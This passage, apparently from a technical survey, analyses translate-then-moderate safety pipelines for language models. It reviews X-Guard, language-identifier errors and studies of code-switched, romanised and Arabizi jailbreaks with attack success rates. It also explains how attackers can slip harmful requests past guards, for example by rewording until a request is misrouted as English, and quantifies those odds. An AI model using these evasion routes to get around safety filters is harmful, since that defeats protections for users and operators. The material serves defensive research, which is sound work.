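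In English, though, a simple classifier reading the same hidden states could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy. If harm is easy to recognise in English and hard to recognise in Twi, a guard that reads an English translation should do better than the target model's own refusals, as long as the translation is good.

### A translating guard tested in 132 languages

X-Guard, the research pipeline by Upadhayay and Behzadan, tests this. Its translator is based on mBART-50, an open translation model that covers about 50 languages. The researchers suspected that such models had been trained on little harmful text and might therefore translate it badly. They collected about 39,000 responses, most of them from a model with its safety training removed, and used Google Cloud Translation to translate them into 132 languages. Then they trained mBART-50 to translate the results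 back into English.

The training greatly improved translation quality. Upadhayay and Behzadan measured this with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference version. The average score rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in languages that mBART-50 already covered, and from 3.6, which is close to useless, to 19.1 in the newly added languages.

The guard is a 3-billion-parameter language model that writes a short assessment of the text before labelling it safe or unsafe. Its training labels came from a jury of other AI systems, and a text was labelled unsafe if at least two of them judged it unsafe.

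For the main test, Upadhayay and Behzadan took 500 English texts and had them translated into the other languages, which gave about 65,000 test items:

| | English | Average over 132 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Unsafe texts flagged | 96% | 65% |
| Safe texts passed | 99% | 77% |

The pipeline's 70.4% accuracy is not impressive, since about 55% of the texts were unsafe and a guard that labelled everything unsafe would have scored about 55%. The pipeline missed about a third of the unsafe texts and blocked almost a quarter of the safe ones, so the operator can't fix the problem just by moving the threshold.

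Both columns used the same guard and the same underlying texts, so nearly all of the difference must come from translating the texts out of English and back. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They also warn that a translator adds a point of failure, and they describe the system as a proof of concept that needs more training before production use.

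Applied to these figures, the formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of t, the chance that the harmful sense survives. The share of harmful texts that the guard flags, td + (1 − t)f, was 0.65 here, and d was 0.96. The test didn't measure f, the chance that the guard flags a garbled text. If the guard flags garbled harmful texts as often as it flagged safe texts after translation (23%), t is about 0.58. If it flags them only as often as it flagged safe English texts (1%), t is about 0.67. So the harmful sense survived roughly three times out of five, averaged over languages that differ enormously.

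An attacker can switch languages to get past a guard, as Yong and colleagues did to get past GPT-4's refusals. If a guard flagged 65% of harmful requests in each of four languages, and its misses were independent, 82% of the requests would get past it in at least one language. The true figure is probably lower because some requests are easy to flag in any language. Even when a request gets past the guard, the target model would have to understand it and agree to answer.

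Upadhayay and Behzadan ran a second test with 100 prompts that each mixed several languages. X-Guard labelled 83% of them correctly, against 62% for Llama Guard 3, a native multilingual guard from Meta. Half of the prompts were harmless, so guessing would score about 50%.

The comparison favours X-Guard because its language identifier checks for this particular style of prompt and its translator then handles each part separately. Llama Guard 3 had no such preparation, and its list of supported languages includes none of the five that Upadhayay and Behzadan used. The result shows that a pipeline can cope with an attack its builders anticipated, but an attacker can change the format.

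### The trouble with machine-translated tests

In X-Guard's main test, as in many multilingual safety tests, the non-English text is machine-translated. This is a weakness because such text may be unusually easy to translate back.

Suppose a test designer starts with the English word "weeds". A translation system will probably produce "malas hierbas", the standard Spanish term, which another system can easily translate back to "weeds". A gardener in Buenos Aires might instead write "yuyos", which can also mean medicinal herbs. The test would never include that word, because nothing in the English would lead a translation system to produce it.

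Translated text often keeps the word order and phrasing of the original language and rarely contains local slang. Linguists call these traces translationese. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that their system has picked up translationese from its data and struggles with slang and idioms. The bias may be especially strong because Google's service produced both the training data and the test data, so their translator in effect learned to reverse the output of one particular translation system.

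The test texts were also model responses rather than user requests. A long response may mention the harmful subject many times, so the guard can still detect it when the translator garbles several sentences, but a one-line request may depend on a single word. This is another reason the pipeline might do worse on the messages it would have to screen in practice.

However, another bias makes the pipeline look worse than it is. Google Translate sometimes destroys a text's harmful meaning when translating out of English. The translation keeps the original's "unsafe" label, so a guard that passes the resulting nonsense is marked wrong. These errors are probably most common in the languages with the least data. It isn't obvious which bias is larger, so 70.4% could be too high or too low.

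Researchers can remove bad translations by discarding any prompt whose meaning changes when it is translated into the other language and back. This improves the test of a target model, but it would ruin the test of a translating guard, because it removes the texts that the guard's translator is most likely to get wrong. Human checks are a better remedy. In *AfriGuard*, for example, which covers ten African languages, people evaluate the material after it is generated and before it is translated. Even then, the prompts don't begin as a native speaker's own words.

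A machine-translated test is a realistic model of an attacker who speaks only English, since that person would use a translation tool, as Yong and colleagues did. It is a poor model of a fluent speaker, who can choose words that no translation tool would produce.

### Text from native speakers

When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations in MultiJail with machine translations, ChatGPT's unsafe rate went from 10.2% to 11.2%, so the source of the translation made little difference to the target model. But the experiment had no translating guard. The human translators also had instructions to preserve the meaning of an English original, which leaves less room for slang than writing from scratch.

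LoDNA's localised prompts are closer to natural speech. Oppong and colleagues estimated how likely the models were to begin their answer with a standard refusal phrase, and the average was about 1% for both literal and localised prompts. This measure misses refusals worded differently, so the true refusal rates may be higher. Native speakers who read the answers found that in several cases the literal prompts preserved the original intent more reliably, while the localised ones exposed further misunderstandings. A translator might well misunderstand the same phrases, but Oppong and colleagues didn't test one.

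Bell and colleagues' study of social media posts is still the best evidence on translating text that people wrote themselves. They found that translation helped less in languages with less web text, which suggests that X-Guard's decline outside English is more than an artefact of its test data. Their pipelines were built to detect toxic comments, though, not dangerous requests.

None of these studies ran the same translating guard on native and machine-translated versions of the same harmful requests. For this comparison, researchers could describe goals to native speakers and ask them to write the requests without seeing any English version. Bilingual colleagues would translate the requests into English, and a machine would translate the English back into the original language. If the guard flagged 65% of the machine's versions and 45% of the native speakers' versions, the usual test with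 machine-translated requests would overstate the pipeline's detection rate by 20 points. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* calls for safety datasets that people write natively in African languages, which would supply the native requests for this experiment.

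## What happens when the language identifier is wrong?

If the language identifier labels a Spanish message as English, a router like the one Upadhayay and Behzadan built sends it to the English guard without translating it, so the quality of the translator makes no difference.

### How a program recognises a language

Most identifiers recognise a language by its spelling patterns rather than the meaning of its words. They break the text into character n-grams, which are runs of n letters. With n = 3, the word "malas" contains "mal", "ala" and "las".

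In the popular fastText design, each word and n-gram has a list of numbers that the program learned from labelled text. The program combines these lists into one for the whole message and uses it to calculate a score for every language it knows. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(language) = exp(score for that language) / sum of exp(score) over all known languages

Suppose the gardener's message scores 6 for Spanish, 5 for Portuguese and 4 for Galician, with negligible scores for everything else. The probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the label is Spanish. An operator can also set a threshold and withhold the label when the top probability falls below it. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) describe a threshold of 0.5 in *OpenLID-v3*, a report on improving an open identifier, and this message would pass it. If the scores were 6, 5.8 and 5.5, Spanish would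 still come first, but with only 41%, so the message would get no label.

*What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) presents UniLID, a language identifier that stores how common each word fragment is in each language. For every language, UniLID finds the most probable way to split the message into fragments and multiplies the fragments' probabilities. It then picks the language that gives the message the highest probability.

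The identifier picks one language from a fixed list. According to *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025), researchers typically set up the task this way.

### Where the labels go wrong

A short message gives the identifier little to work with, so one name or misspelling can outweigh everything else. Meister and colleagues trained UniLID and a fastText identifier on Wikipedia text and tested them on other kinds of writing. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of texts with a given label that really are in that language) and recall (the share of texts in the language that get its label):

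F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over languages, fastText scored 0.85 on formal legal text and 0.16 on short sentences contributed by volunteers. UniLID scored 0.87 and 0.42. The short sentences were also noisier, so their length explains only part of the lower scores.

Closely related languages share much of their spelling. A later version of OpenLID, the identifier that Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2023) introduced in *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification*, listed Serbian only in Cyrillic script, so it labelled Serbian in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian. Fedorova and colleagues report that half of the text labelled Bosnian in one large web dataset was Serbian. Such errors are bad for a dataset but probably not for moderation, because speakers of these languages mostly understand one another and a translator for one should handle the others.

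Text in an unlisted language is more worrying, since every available label is wrong. Fedorova and colleagues found that, even with a confidence threshold, certain labels become a "trash bin" for unlisted languages and for text that isn't language. They added a label for non-language, such as computer code. Adding one for "any other language" is harder because, as *Open-Set Language Identification* (2017) points out, developers can collect plenty of examples of the languages they want but can hardly characterise all the others.

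One label can't describe a message in two languages. In *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think*, Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024) let OpenLID return every language with a probability above 0.3. It returned exactly the right answer 92.6% of the time on clean text in a single language. On sentences that mix languages (code-switched text), it did so only 0.6% to 3.7% of the time, depending on the test set.

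More recent identifiers have not solved this. In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) checked the top two guesses of several identifiers on code-switched text. Most found both languages in close to 0% of cases, and the best result for any language pair was 16%. In about half of cases they found only one, with a strong bias towards dominant languages such as English.

That bias matters because a mixed message labelled English skips translation, but the bias isn't universal. In Burchell and colleagues' Turkish–English test, OpenLID labelled 214 of the 376 sentences as Turkish alone and 25 as English alone. A router using those labels would have sent about 7% of the sentences to the guard untranslated.

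### Clean benchmarks and web text

Identifiers often score almost perfectly on standard benchmarks, as van der Goot (2025) notes in *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification*. Benchmark text tends to be carefully written and professionally translated, unlike most chat messages.

To test language identifiers on more realistic text, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to label lines of web text in 109 languages for *CommonLID*. They then tested eight identifiers, scoring each only on the languages it covers. GlotLID, which has the widest coverage, averaged an F1 of 96.5% on the clean FLORES+ benchmark and 68.6% on the web text. OpenLID fell from 90.4% to 68.0%.

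These figures don't mean that a third of web messages would go astray. The average gives a language with very few lines as much weight as one with thousands. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MixLID*, report the share of correct labels on the same two datasets, for languages that their own identifier also covers. The error rates work out as follows:

| Identifier | Wrong labels, clean text | Wrong labels, web text |
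|---|---|---|
| GlotLID-v3 | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| OpenLID-v3 | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| MixLID | 0.2% | about 3% |

Errors are at least seven times as common on web text as on the clean benchmark, although the comparison isn't exact because the benchmark covers 110 of these languages and the web text only 58. The true gap may be larger, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to use existing identifiers to find text for their volunteers to label. Their sample therefore probably underrepresents writing that those identifiers fail to recognise.

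An identifier that scores well on benchmarks can also be wrong most of the time when it labels text as a rare language. Fedorova and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which an identifier with a median F1 of 98% on benchmark data produced web collections with a median precision of only 5%. This happens because text in other languages is so much more common that even a low error rate produces many wrong labels. If one message in 10,000 is in a rare language and 0.2% of all other messages get its label by mistake, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones by about 20 to 1.

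### What each error does to the pipeline

When the identifier labels a non-English message as English, the English guard classifies text it was not built for. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used an identifier to remove English lines while cleaning their data, it mistook so much text in five other languages for English that they had to exempt those languages from the filter.

If a misidentified prompt reaches the guard untranslated, the guard can flag harmless text or miss harmful text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested a classifier whose typical score for harmless sentences ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. A single threshold therefore gives Portuguese speakers more false positives and French speakers less protection. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), one guard flagged fewer than 10% of requests for misinformation in a low-resource language, while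 its rates in other languages often exceeded 30% to 50%. Both results show how unpredictable a guard can be on untranslated text, though neither involves a routing error.

Skipping translation also removes the main advantage of the in-line arrangement. The guard and the target model still receive the same text, but it is now the untranslated original, which the target model may understand much better than the guard does.

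A wrong non-English label can instead change the meaning of the translation, because some translators need to be told the source language. A Brazilian gardener who asks about watering a "vaso" means a plant pot, but in Spanish the word means a drinking glass. If the identifier labels the question as Spanish, the guard may receive a question about watering a glass. None of the evaluations above passed the labels on to a translator, so they don't show how often a wrong label removes the harmful meaning from a translation.

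Sometimes the router has no usable label, either because the identifier is unsure or because it correctly names a language that the translator doesn't support. When Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) released GlotLID, it recognised 1,665 languages, while X-Guard's translator was trained for 132. For these cases, the operator needs a default that either lets the text through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed).

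Failing closed is safer, but it can block harmless text from bilingual users. In Burchell and colleagues' test, OpenLID returned no label for 12% of the mixed Spanish–English sentences, compared with about 0.1% of the clean text. An operator who failed closed would block all of that 12%, including the harmless sentences. Raising the confidence threshold would block more. It would also turn some wrong labels into missing ones, which helps only if the pipeline handles unlabeled text safely.

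### Letting the translator work out the language

A general language model can translate a message into English without being told its language. This removes errors caused by wrong source labels and lets the router process messages that have no label. The model can still misread "vaso", and it can't translate a language it hasn't learned.

Automatic detection also doesn't help with messages that never reach the translator. If the router still uses an identifier to pick out the English messages, a Spanish message labelled English skips the translator as before. Some translation services with automatic detection may run an identifier internally, in which case the same error can happen there instead.

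Language models are not necessarily better than dedicated identifiers at recognising languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared GlotLID with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-5 scored nearly as well on 76 widely supported languages (an F1 of 91.8% against GlotLID's 93.5%) but much worse in a comparison focused on African languages (66.6% against 90.6%). This is only indirect evidence about translation, because a model may translate a sentence well without being able to name its language.

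### Why an average error rate understates the risk

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that deliberately misroutes harmful requests through a moderation pipeline. The risk is inferred from the components' error rates, and an invented example shows why those rates can be misleading.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 non-English messages a day, ten of them harmful, and the language identifier mislabels 3% of the messages as English. About 300 messages a day then skip translation, nearly all of them harmless. A harmful message skips translation about once every three days.

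An attacker can keep rewording one request until the identifier gets it wrong. If every wording has an independent 3% chance of being mislabelled, the chance that at least one of n wordings skips translation is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

This is 26% after ten wordings, 78% after 50 and 95% after 100.

The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose 90% of messages are long and clean, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 10% are short or mixed, with an error rate of 25.5%. The average is still 3%, but an attacker who tries ten short or mixed wordings has a 95% chance of causing at least one error. Counting flags per account may not reveal this search, because several popular identifiers are free to download and the attacker can test wordings on them and send only those that work.

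A misrouted request still has to get past the guard. In the imaginary language that both the model and the translator handled well, 7.5% of attacks succeeded before counting refusals. If the English guard flags 30% of untranslated harmful requests, a misrouted one succeeds 0.98 × 0.7 = 69% of the time. With 3% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate rises only from 7.5% to 9.4%, so the problem would be hard to detect in a test on typical requests. But an attacker who has found a misrouted wording has a 69% chance of success and can reuse it, since an unchanged identifier will normally give the same text the same label.

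### Better labels, or less reliance on them

One remedy is to label each part of a message separately, so that the router can send the Spanish words to the translator even when the rest is in English. MixLID labels each token, which is a word or part of a word. Hong and colleagues trained it first on about 123 million single-language examples and then on about 634,000 mixed ones. In a test covering 11 language pairs, it labelled 54% of tokens correctly after the first stage and 93% after the second. Three older tools scored between 34% and 72%. MixLID did equally well on a second test set, which covered only three pairs.

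At 93% accuracy, a 15-word request contains about one wrong label, which could fall on the word that makes the request harmful. The accuracy of word labels also has a limit. *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching* (2016) describes a corpus in which human annotators assigned almost 7% of the distinct words to more than one language. In a Turkish–German corpus, annotators disagreed about whether "leggings" is an English word or has become part of German.

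Another remedy is to keep several candidate language labels, translate the message once for each, and block it if the guard flags any translation. Doing this for every message takes a lot of compute, and each extra translation adds another chance of a false positive. If each translation of a harmless message has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one of three is flagged is about 14%.

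The operator can limit the extra work by doing this only when the top two scores are close. Meister and colleagues use a similar rule to correct labels. When UniLID picks a language it tends to over-predict, and that language scores only slightly higher than the runner-up, the program looks for a replacement among the top five. On one clean benchmark, the rule re-examined only 0.7% of the lines. Together with another correction, it raised the average F1 from 0.60 to 0.78 for languages with fewer than 500 training examples. But a rule based on close scores can't catch a wrong label that scores well above the runner-up.

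The most direct remedy is to translate every message, whatever its label, with a translator that infers the source language. English text should come back mostly unchanged, and no message can skip translation by being mislabeled as English. However, the operator then translates some messages unnecessarily, and the translator may tone down English that the guard would have flagged. To catch such cases, the operator can run the guard on both the original and the translation and use the higher score, but this adds a second guard run and produces more false positives.

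## How well does the pipeline read mixed languages and romanised text?

Bilingual people often code-switch, mixing languages in a single message. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a dataset of Hindi mixed with English, gives an example that begins "Kal mujhe ऑफिस जाना hai" (I have to go to the office tomorrow) and ends in English with a warning about traffic. Some of the Hindi is in Latin letters, while the English words "office" and "traffic" are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Writing a language in a script other than its usual one is called transliteration, or romanisation when that script is Latin.

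Most people who mix languages or romanise text are not trying to evade a filter. Over half of the world's population is bilingual or multilingual, according to *COMI-LINGUA*. *Going PLACES* (2026), which collected test prompts for image generators from people in the Global South, describes mixing local and colonial languages as common in everyday communication. One contributor asked in English for a picture of animals on a ranch, but used a local word for "animals".

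Most experiments on mixed-language and romanised text test whether the target model refuses a harmful request, and some test whether a guard flags the original text. Very few test a guard on translated text, which is the only kind of test that applies directly to the pipeline.

### Translating a mixed sentence

Gautam, Gupta and Shrivastava (2021) point out in *Translate and Classify* that language software trained on single-language text tends to do poorly on mixed text. Suppose a gardener asks, "Can I put a red over the fresas to keep the birds off?" In Spanish, "red" means net and "fresas" means strawberries. A translator might copy "fresas" into its English output as if it were a name, or drop it. It might also read "red" as the English colour. This error is the hardest to detect because the output contains only ordinary English words. If the translator makes the same mistake with the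 one word that makes a request harmful, the guard receives a harmless sentence.

A large target model has a good chance of answering the gardener correctly, since something that goes over strawberries and keeps birds off is probably a net. The model has probably also trained on a lot of mixed-language web text. It only has to work out what the user wants, while the translator has to find the right English for every word.

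Translators can learn to handle mixed text. Gautam and colleagues used mBART, the model family behind X-Guard's translator, to translate mixed Hindi and English into English, then classified the output with English models. They reported state-of-the-art results on two tasks. A translate-then-moderate pipeline has the same design, but neither task involved harmful requests. They also retrained the classifiers on translated text, which gave the classifiers a chance to adapt to the translator's usual mistakes, whereas an off-the-shelf English guard has not had this training.

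Training data for this kind of translation is scarce. The organisers of a 2022 translation competition, described in *Shared Task*, offered 13,738 pairs of Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) and English sentences as the main training set, whereas major language pairs have millions. One of the two measures they used to score entries was the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) / words in the reference translation

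A 15-word translation with one wrong word has an error rate of about 7%, whether the mistranslated word is "the" or "poison". A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that a translator keeps the words a guard needs.

X-Guard appears to be the only safety guard tested on translations of mixed text. Upadhayay and Behzadan built it to translate text piece by piece, which works when each piece is a whole question in one language. This would not help the gardener, because it is impossible to tell from "red" alone which language the word belongs to.

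### Do models refuse mixed requests?

In Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, the subject was the target model's refusals, with no guard in front of it. They made mixed-language versions of the 315 harmful prompts in MultiJail, the dataset by Deng and colleagues. Each version drew on up to ten languages and contained about eight on average. They tested ten models and reported attack success rates in both English and mixed text for six of them:

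| Model | English | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5% | 46.7% |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.1% | 43.2% |

Yoo and colleagues report that mixing languages produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English alone, but this figure does not follow from the table. The average success rate across the six models more than doubled, from 14.2% in English to 30.4% on mixed text. The table does support the broader claim that mixing languages makes attacks more successful, since the rate rose against every model.

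They then varied the mixtures, generating about 161,000 prompts for GPT-4o and the small Llama model. Success rates rose with the number of languages, and even mixing two was more effective than using one. To study language resources separately, they fixed the number of languages at six and gave each language a score from 0 for English to 3 for low-resource languages. Prompts with higher total scores succeeded more often, so the effect does not come only from the number of languages.

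The models still gave relevant responses to most mixed-language prompts. The rate was 78% to 88% on harmless questions that mixed up to ten languages, compared with 95% to 99% in English, and 65% to 85% on harmful mixed prompts. Yoo and colleagues infer that harmful content itself makes a query harder to understand. This is possible, but the harmless questions were on general knowledge and used a partly different set of languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harmfulness.

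The wording of the translations also mattered. When a language model rather than people translated the prompts before they were mixed, comprehension rose in five of the six models, and attack success rates fell in the models where they had been above a few percent. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the human translations contained slang and indirect expressions that were harder for the models to recognise as harmful. A translating guard could have the same difficulty with slang, but they did not test one.

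Few people write in eight languages at once, and these models are now old, but more recent work suggests that mixing is still a problem. A survey by Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (2026), reports that language models are often less grammatical, factually accurate and safe on mixed text. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) tested whether three small open models refused culturally specific prompts. Attack success rose from 37% in English to 69% on mixed text in one model, from 75% to 84% in another and from 74% to 85% in the third. The last two already answered most of the English requests, so their rates had less room to rise.

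### Mixed languages in speech

Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, tested nine models that accept spoken requests, again with no guard. They translated 100 harmful requests and 100 matching harmless ones from English into German, Spanish, French and Italian. They then had GPT-4o replace about half of the words with words from a second language, and used a speech synthesiser to produce the audio. Native speakers checked the results. The average responses to harmful requests were:

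| Response | One language | English and one other | Two languages, neither English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Harmful answer | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |
| Off-topic answer | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |

Mixing English with another language made almost no difference to the average rate of harmful answers, and the rate fell in three of the nine models. The evidence is stronger for pairs without English, where the rate rose in eight models. But some of that rise may come from removing English rather than from mixing, because the single-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest rate. The differences between models were far larger than the effect of mixing. Averaged over all language settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 5% of the requests and Voxtral, an open model, to 48%.

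The harmless requests make it possible to separate poor comprehension from poor safety. The models carried out 70.9% of them in a single language but only 55.7% when they mixed two languages other than English, and off-topic answers more than tripled. Worse comprehension alone should have made harmful answers rarer too, but they became more common, so Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that mixing languages weakens safety as well as comprehension.

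The argument is sound, but the measurement behind it is somewhat uncertain. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and it agreed with human annotators least often, 77% of the time, on the language pair without English that they checked. Most disagreements were about whether an answer was harmful or just off topic, so the measured fall in refusals is more reliable than the measured rise in harmful answers.

In one experiment, they told each model to restate an unclear request in English and confirm what the user meant before answering, which resembles an English pivot inside the target model. Averaged over the nine models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 76% to 84%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 26% to 59%. GPT-4o's refusals of harmless requests rose from 11% to 89%.

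This is a poor trade, but it might not apply to a translating guard. The instruction combined restating the request with checking its intent, so the checking may have caused the extra refusals. A separate guard also has a threshold that the operator can adjust. A text pipeline would have to transcribe a spoken request first, and any word lost in transcription would also be missing from the translation.

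### Guards that read the mixed text itself

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, tested four open guards on raw text, without translating it into English first. They assembled seven datasets of toxic or unsafe text, three of them only in English, which they put into eight other languages with Google Translate. For mixed text, they used the prompts from Yoo and colleagues. They scored the guards with F1, the combination of precision and recall, here shown out of 100:

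| Guard | English | Other single languages | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 94.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
| MD-Judge | 92.3 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

An F1 score can make a guard look better than it is when the test contains only harmful prompts. Precision is then always 100%, because the guard has no harmless prompt to flag by mistake. If all 315 prompts count as unsafe, the share that the guard flags is

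recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

By this measure, MD-Judge flagged about 86% of the English prompts and 33% of the mixed-language ones, while Llama Guard 3 fell from 67% to 60%. A guard that flagged everything would also get a perfect score on this test. This matters for Aegis-Defensive in particular, since Yang and colleagues found that it flagged a lot of harmless text in low-resource languages.

All four guards did worse on mixed text than on English, but three did at least as well on it as on text entirely in another language. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *PolyGuard*, where they ran eleven guards on the raw text of English, translated and mixed versions of one safety dataset. Every guard had a lower F1 on mixed text than on English, but ten of the eleven did better on mixed text than on translated text. MD-Judge scored 83.0 on English, 42.5 on translated text and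 74.1 on mixed text. The highest-scoring guard, one of their PolyGuard models trained in 17 languages, scored 87.9, 83.0 and 85.1 in the same order.

A likely explanation is that mixed text still contains English words that the guard can recognise. If so, a mixed message that the router mistakes for English is less likely to get past the guard than one entirely in another language. The guard may still miss a message whose harmful word isn't in English, and average scores don't show how often this happens. The result also depends on the mixture. On the prompts from Yoo and colleagues, MD-Judge fell from 91.2 to 50.0, while the best PolyGuard model fell only from 95.2 to 90.0. *MrGuard* (2025) tests another guard on English combined with one other language, on the grounds that this is more realistic than a mixture of ten.

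### When a language has no fixed spelling

Romanised text is hard to translate even when the message is in one language. Hindi has a standard spelling in Devanagari, but people spell it in many ways in Latin letters, as *Ceasing hate withMoH* (2021), a study of hate speech detection, points out. The Hindi word for "not" can appear as "nahin", "nahi" or "nhi". If each word in a five-word sentence has three common spellings, the sentence can be written in 3⁵ = 243 ways. A translator's training data may include only a few of them, or none if all its Hindi was in Devanagari.

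Language models and modern translators divide text into tokens. A common spelling may be a single token whose meaning the translator has learned from thousands of examples. An unusual spelling breaks into short fragments that mean little by themselves. Other romanised words are spelled like English ones. "Main" is Hindi for "I", and "the" can mean "were". An English guard that receives the untranslated text has the same problem, because it associates these words with their English meanings.

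Arabizi is Arabic written in Latin letters, often with digits for sounds that those letters lack. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested whether five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters refuse requests in this form when no guard screens the prompts. They used 210 harmful prompts and 520 harmless ones, each in standard Arabic, two dialects, Arabizi and a version with artificial noise.

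| Model | Harmful refused, standard Arabic | Harmful refused, Arabizi | Harmless refused, standard Arabic | Harmless refused, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8% | 70.0% | 10.8% | 45.0% |
| Fanar 9B | 93.3% | 43.8% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 83.8% | 16.0% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.2% | 22.9% | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% |

On average, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 91% in standard Arabic to 50% in Arabizi. In the Egyptian and Levantine dialects they fell only to 83% and 85%, so changing the script reduced refusals much more than changing the dialect. ALLaM and Llama still refused most harmful prompts in Arabizi, but they also refused almost half of the harmless ones. They seem to refuse partly because the text is unfamiliar.

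A separate guard model, Qwen3Guard, decided which answers counted as refusals. Its labels matched human judgments 90% of the time in standard Arabic but only 77.5% of the time in Arabizi, where human annotators also disagreed more often. If it makes errors equally often in both directions, the rate it reports is

measured rate = 0.775 × true rate + 0.225 × (1 − true rate)

Such errors would leave the Arabizi average roughly where it is, because a true rate of 50% is also measured as 50%, but they could still distort the figures for individual models. In a human check covering all the forms of Arabic, 44 responses to harmful prompts were not effective refusals. Only 25 of these were harmful, and the others included confused answers and safe redirections.

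Zbib and colleagues then gave the models extra safety training on harmful prompts in standard Arabic. All five refused more harmful Arabizi prompts afterwards, but none refused as many as 90%, and three still refused fewer than 55%. The training carried over only partly from one script to the other, so a small model like these might gain a lot from a guard that translates prompts before checking them, if the translator can read Arabizi.

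Larger models had shown a similar weakness earlier. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) reports that GPT-4's direct refusals fell from 92% in Arabic script to 13% in one romanised form, while its unsafe answers rose only from 2.5% to 12%. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) attributes a safety gap in Hindi mixed with English to how tokenizers split unusual spellings.

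### Restoring the usual script

A pipeline can normalise romanised words by converting them back to their usual script before translating them. *Joining Hands* (2017), a study of grammatical analysis in mixed text, describes a model that maps both standard and non-standard romanised Hindi words to their standard Devanagari forms. The translator then receives one spelling of each word instead of many. But the system first has to decide which words are Hindi. For example, "main" is an English word and also a romanised spelling of the Hindi word for "I". If the system labels the Hindi word as English, it leaves it unconverted. If it converts the English word into Devanagari, the translator will probably turn it into "I".

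*Towards Offensive Language Identification for Tamil Code-Mixed YouTube Comments and Posts* (2021) proposes translating some words and transliterating others before a classifier judges the comment, because the available models had been trained on languages in their native scripts. This is close to testing a guard on translated text, but the classifier was looking for offensive comments rather than harmful requests to a language model.

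Any test of such a conversion step needs realistic spelling. Zbib and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write their Arabizi prompts, and annotators rated 22 of the 30 they checked as natural or mostly natural. A language model may also spell more consistently than people do. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its synthetic Hinglish, which lacks the inconsistent switching, varied transliteration and personal styles of real writers. A translator that handles synthetic text well could therefore still fail on an ordinary message from a bilingual user.

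## What do unusual characters and encodings do to each component?

A computer can store two words that look identical on screen as different sequences of numbers. The translator, the guard and the target model all work from the numbers, so they can interpret the same word differently even when any person would read it without trouble.

### Code points and glyphs

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin letter "a" is U+0061, while the Cyrillic letter "а", used in Russian, is U+0430. A font supplies each character's glyph, the shape that appears on the screen. Most fonts draw these two letters the same way, so they are called homoglyphs.

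Some characters are invisible. A zero-width space takes up no room but marks where a line may break. Others control how neighbouring letters join, or switch between left-to-right and right-to-left text, as when an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase.

The same letter can also have more than one encoding. The "ñ" in "jalapeño" can be a single code point, or an "n" followed by a separate tilde that the font draws on top of it, so the word has either eight or nine code points. Both versions are correct, but a program that compares them code point by code point will treat them as different words.

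### What normalisation merges

Normalisation converts different character sequences for the same text into one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four such forms. NFD splits combined characters into their parts, so "ñ" becomes "n" plus a tilde. NFC splits them and then puts them back together. NFKD and NFKC work like NFD and NFC respectively, but also replace stylistic variants, such as superscripts and joined letters, with ordinary characters.

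The two recombining forms have these effects on some harmless words:

| Stored text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "jalapeño" with a separate tilde | Single "ñ" | Single "ñ" |
| "fig" with "fi" as one joined character | Unchanged | Ordinary "fig" |
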